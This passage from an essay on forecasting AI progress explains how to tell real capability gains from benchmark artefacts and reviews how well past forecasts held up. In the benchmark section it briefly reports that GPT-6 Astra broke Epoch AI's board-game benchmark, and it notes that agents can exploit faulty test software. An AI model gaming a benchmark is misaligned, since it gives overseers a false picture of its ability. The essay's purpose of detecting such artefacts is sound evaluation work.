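A company can buy enough compute for 38,000 attempts but not for 10^30, so the model must be good enough to make the search feasible before more compute can complete it. This is a simplification, because a model working on a real proof can test parts of the argument separately and correct its mistakes. That makes the search much easier, but finding the right parts to test is itself a mathematical skill.

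A checked proof of a hard open problem shows that a system, including any people who helped, could do something nobody had done before, and that the computation spent on it wasn't an unproductive loop. The cost determines how often anyone can repeat it. Suppose each of the 4,000 problems cost $1,000 to attempt, a price invented for illustration. The total would be $4 million, or nearly $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman found for a fixed level of performance, the same results would cost about $830 each a year later.

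These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only become more reliable at things people already know how to do. They fit well with the idea that loops need an external check, because mathematics has the best one available. They don't test whether a system can choose research problems, since other people had already chosen these and agreed that they mattered. A system could prove theorems that no person could and still choose the wrong experiment when nobody can tell it what counts as success.

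Some evidence suggests that models have begun to contribute ideas to AI research as well. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about the initial training. According to The Rundown AI, one of the researchers had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

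## Tests a forecaster can apply

AI models rarely prove famous theorems, so forecasters usually have to judge a new model by its benchmark scores. A higher score can come from more computation, better methods or something other than ability. Six tests help tell these apart. Outsiders can run most of them at least roughly, but no single test is enough.

### Check the benchmark

It makes sense to examine the benchmark before the score. OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues also used, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

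Broken tasks can make scores too low or too high. If 30% of a test's tasks are broken and no model can pass them, a model that solves every working task scores 70%, and its successors seem to have reached a plateau. Progress below that level also looks smaller than it is. A model that improves from 50% to 80% on the working tasks gains only 21 points on the whole test. If the broken tasks instead accept wrong programs, a model that solves half of the working tasks scores 65%. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens hardly helped on SWE-Bench Pro, and impossible tasks may explain part of that. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes growing evidence that apparent plateaus can come from errors by the judge or limits of the test.

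Answer keys can be wrong too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a check by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 12 models 5,406 multiple-choice questions and looked for questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key. Errors in just over 1% of all the questions matter when the best models score close to 100%, but they are too few to explain a gain of 10 points. The check misses any question on which the models make the same mistake as the key.

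Tests for agents can fail in more ways. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) lists unreliable checking programs, leaked tasks and software that an agent can exploit. He recommends control submissions. For example, a forecaster can submit an empty answer and a correct one. If the empty answer passes or the correct one fails, the scores mean little. Experienced designers also miss such faults. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

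Epoch AI began publishing benchmark reviews in October 2026 so that others wouldn't have to do all this checking themselves. In one batch that month, it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports possible serious flaws in only 5% of the thousands of benchmarks that a Stanford team evaluated. Epoch AI's batch is too small to contradict that much lower rate.

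After removing the bad tasks, the forecaster can then score the old and new models again. If the gain was real, the new model should still lead, whether the gain came from compute or better methods. Lewis would add that removing a third of the tasks also changes what a point means, so the sizes of the old and new leads can't be compared.

The lead should also be larger than chance could produce. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts, recommends comparing models statistically. Epoch AI's index now supports such comparisons. Stewart gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 3 points less, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score.

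### Give both models the same inference budget

A forecaster can give an old and a new model the same tasks, tools and spending limit, and repeat the comparison at several limits. Ord's argument implies that the new model's lead should shrink a lot when it can't use more inference compute than the old one. If better methods produced the gain, most of the lead should remain. The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given score is evidence of this kind for better methods, though prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency.

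Lewis accepts that this test can show which model is better at a given budget, but the ranking may change with the budget. Suppose the old model solves 50% of the tasks with 1 million tokens and 55% with 10 million, while the new one solves 48% and 70% at those budgets. A forecaster who tried only the smaller budget would report a decline. The test should therefore include budgets large enough that more tokens no longer improve either model's score.

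A larger model does more calculation for each token, so equal tokens don't mean equal compute. Scores also depend on the scaffolding. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffolding moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI finds a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code to measure how much AI can do. If two companies each publish a score from their own scaffolding, a difference of a few points may come entirely from the scaffolding.

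### Subtract the effect of training compute

A forecaster who knows the training compute of two successive models can split the gain between compute and software, but the split for any one pair depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. The trend over several releases is more reliable.

Suppose three releases come out a year apart, each with ten times the training compute of the one before, and gain 8, 9 and 12 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, software added 3, 4 and 7. If it adds 3 points, software added 5, 6 and 9. Either way, the contribution from software rises by 4 points. That contribution should keep rising if gains compound, but if Whitfill and colleagues are right, it should stay level while compute grows steadily and fall when that growth slows. Lewis's objection also applies, since new benchmarks can stretch the scale for later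 releases, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation on a fixed set of tests.

Forecasters can easily overlook the compute used to produce synthetic data, which makes them overestimate progress in software. Industry-wide compute totals are easier to find but less useful. Stewart reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capability progress sped up over the same period, which is weak evidence against the idea that compute alone determines the rate of progress. But companies can train larger models by giving training a bigger share of their chips, so slower growth in total compute needn't mean slower growth in the compute used for training runs.

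### Try new tasks and neglected skills

If a model was trained on a benchmark's answers, it should do worse on similar tasks written after its training ended. The new tasks may also be harder, so the forecaster should give both the benchmark and the new tasks to an older model too.

| | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tasks | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| New tasks | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

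In this invented example, the older model's score falls by 5 points, which suggests that the new tasks are slightly harder. The newer model's score falls by 20, so about 15 points of its original lead probably came from familiarity with the published tasks. If the older model had also seen those tasks, familiarity would account for part of its 5-point fall, and the newer model would have gained more than 15 points from familiarity.

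This test is good at detecting scores that don't reflect ability. It can't show whether a lead came from more compute or better methods, because the lead should survive in both cases. It can also miss training aimed at a type of task, since a company that has built thousands of practice problems of one kind will do well on new ones of the same kind. Writing new tasks is becoming more expensive. A participant in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* expects the cost to keep rising as AI masters more impressive tasks, but thinks people will pay if they care enough about the answers.

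A broader check is to measure skills that the developer had no reason to train. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that one reason benchmarks can exaggerate what models do at work is that models are trained for the test. On Epoch AI's own office tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may still be unusable, so this score doesn't show that the models could complete 65% of the tasks.

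If a larger training run caused the gain, the model should improve at many things, since predicting a wide range of text draws on many skills. Better methods could produce a broad or a narrow gain. If the score rose without any gain in ability, the model should not improve elsewhere and may get worse, as Zhong and colleagues' model did at medical questions while its mathematics score rose. Research judgement is especially relevant to whether gains will compound, because a loop that improves only programming will eventually be held up while people choose the experiments.

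Outsiders can only guess which skills a developer has neglected, and the guess goes out of date. Once a test of a neglected skill becomes popular, companies have a reason to train for it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that companies know how to raise a score, though it is expensive, but nobody has an equally clear method for making meaningful benchmarks.

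### Plot the gain from each round of a loop, and know when to stop

To find out whether a loop is becoming less productive, its operator can record what each round costs and how much it improves results on held-out problems, which are never used for training or for choosing between versions. The cost should include failed runs and the compute for writing and filtering examples. If loops need outside correction, the gain per dollar should fall from round to round and recover only when new information or a better check is added. If gains compound, each version should be better at producing the next, so the gain per dollar should hold steady or rise. Lewis would object that a point gained at 50% isn't equal to a point gained at 95%. But if the model solves no new problems for several rounds, the loop has stalled however gains are measured.

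The operator can also use this record to decide when to stop. Suppose a loop produces these results, and spending the money instead on new problems with correct answers would raise the score by 1 point per $1,000.

| Round | Held-out score | Gain in points | Cost | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | | | |
| 1 | 46% | 6 | $2,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | $2,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 50.6% | 0.6 | $2,000 | 0.3 |
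| 4 | 51% | 0.4 | $2,000 | 0.2 |

One poor round could be bad luck, so the operator should judge the last two rounds together and allow for chance. Rounds 3 and 4 gained 1 point for $4,000. If there are 1,000 held-out problems and the versions before and after those two rounds got different results on 100 of them, the margin of error is about 2 points. Even at the top of that range, the two rounds would have gained 3 points, or 0.75 per $1,000, less than the alternative.

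A reasonable rule is to stop the loop when its last two rounds together gained less per dollar than the best other use of the money would, even after adding the margin of error to their gain. Here that means stopping after round 4. Stopping after round 3 would be too early, because rounds 2 and 3 together gained 4.6 points for $4,000.

The operator should stop sooner and return to the best earlier version if the held-out score or performance on an unrelated skill falls by more than the margin of error. If there is no answer key, Wang and colleagues' learnable information gain can give an early warning. Before the operator abandons the loop for good, one round with new outside input, such as fresh data or a stronger checker, is worth trying. The loop should continue only if the gains return.

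This rule will sometimes stop a loop too early, because success can come suddenly after a long stall, as it did in experiments by Yiyou Sun and others. An operator who tracks partial success, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, has a better chance of noticing progress before the model solves a whole problem.

### One invented release

Suppose a company's new model scores 8 points higher than its predecessor on an index of benchmarks, and a check finds nothing wrong with the benchmarks. The increase could come mostly from added compute, from a real software improvement, or from something that raises scores without improving ability. A forecaster with no reason to favor one of these explanations starts with odds of 1:1:1 and then makes three observations.

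1. With the same inference budget, the new model keeps 6 of its 8 points.
2. It keeps most of its lead on tasks that people wrote after its training.
3. It is hardly any better at skills the company had no reason to train.

Bayes' rule tells the forecaster how to update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood of the observation under each explanation

A likelihood is the chance of seeing that result if the explanation is true. The forecaster has to estimate the likelihoods and might choose the following values.

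| | Mostly compute | Real software gain | Score without ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lead at an equal budget | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Keeps its lead on new tasks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hardly better at untrained skills | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All three multiplied | 0.072 | 0.256 | 0.056 |
| Updated probability | 19% | 67% | 15% |

In the first row, "mostly compute" gets 0.3 because the company may have used the extra compute for training, which an equal inference budget doesn't correct for. "Score without ability" gets 0.7 because a model needs few tokens to repeat a memorised answer. In the last row, "mostly compute" gets a low value because larger training runs usually bring broad gains.

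The updated odds are 0.072 : 0.256 : 0.056, or 9:32:7. Dividing each number by their total of 48 gives the probabilities in the table. A real software gain is now the most likely explanation, with a probability of about two in three. The second observation had cut the chance of a score without ability to 7%, and the third roughly doubled it to 15%.

The result is only as accurate as the likelihoods. If the new tasks closely resemble the old ones, a model trained only for that type of task would often keep its lead, and the 0.1 in the table should perhaps be 0.5. "Score without ability" then becomes the most likely explanation, at 46%, with a real software gain at 42%. Multiplying the rows also assumes that the results are independent under each explanation. If two tests are nearly the same, the forecaster counts the same evidence twice. Even a certain answer would explain only this release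 and wouldn't show whether progress is speeding up.

### What only developers know

The conclusion would change if the developer of this invented model revealed that training took 30 times as much compute as before. At 5 points per tenfold increase, the added compute would account for about 7.4 of the 8 points. If the forecaster considers such a large increase 30% likely under "mostly compute" and 5% likely under each of the other explanations, the probability of "mostly compute" rises from 19% to 58%. The probability of a real software gain falls from 67% to 34%.

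Each of the six tests would be sharper with data that companies keep private.

| Test | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| Benchmark check | Full records of the model's attempts, and how many versions the company tried before publishing a score |
| Equal inference budget | How much computation each token takes, and scores at many budgets |
| Training compute | Compute used for each stage of training and for synthetic data, and how scores rise with compute under fixed methods |
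| New tasks | When the training data ended and which test questions it contained |
| Untrained skills | Which practice tasks and data the company built or bought |
| Gain per round | The cost and result of every round, including those the company abandoned |

Scores for unreleased models matter for all questions about pace. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Anthropic also gave METR its forecasts of a future model's results. Such forecasts would be a good test if companies recorded them before training. If a company predicted a score from compute alone and the model did much better, the difference would be evidence of better methods.

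Companies could allow more checking without publishing everything. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

### How forecasters have fared

Forecasters have recently expected both too much and too little. OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 showed much better benchmark results than people had expected. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the actual release was slower and disappointing by comparison.

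At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, and the speedup might have been a single bump when o3 came out. Greenblatt therefore lowered his probability from 25% to 15% that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028.

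That forecast was too slow. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's horizon would have given about 12 hours by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. METR's change of tasks probably can't explain a difference that large. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a two-week horizon about a year earlier than he expected.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development also look too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of that below 4%, even on its most aggressive assumptions. The speed-up put progress five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. The group looked for the fault in its model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

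These misses are somewhat uncertain because the outcome is an estimate. The low end of METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 times. If that is the true figure and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI's contribution was a speed-up of 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. A forecast that gave an event a 4% chance also isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. But several forecasters missed in the same direction, and the horizon results don't depend on METR's study of Anthropic.

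Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising, since people inside the companies had been warning of fast progress. Trusting insiders would have worked well in 2026, but it doesn't always, as o3's disappointing release showed. The forecasts also tended to rise after an impressive demonstration and fall after a modest release. A forecaster can guard against this by deciding in advance how far from the trend results must be, and for how many releases, before changing the forecast.

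In March 2025, Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts from inside a company. It told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical. By December 2026, with the forecast nearly due, AI had met a standard of that kind in mathematics, but not in most disciplines.
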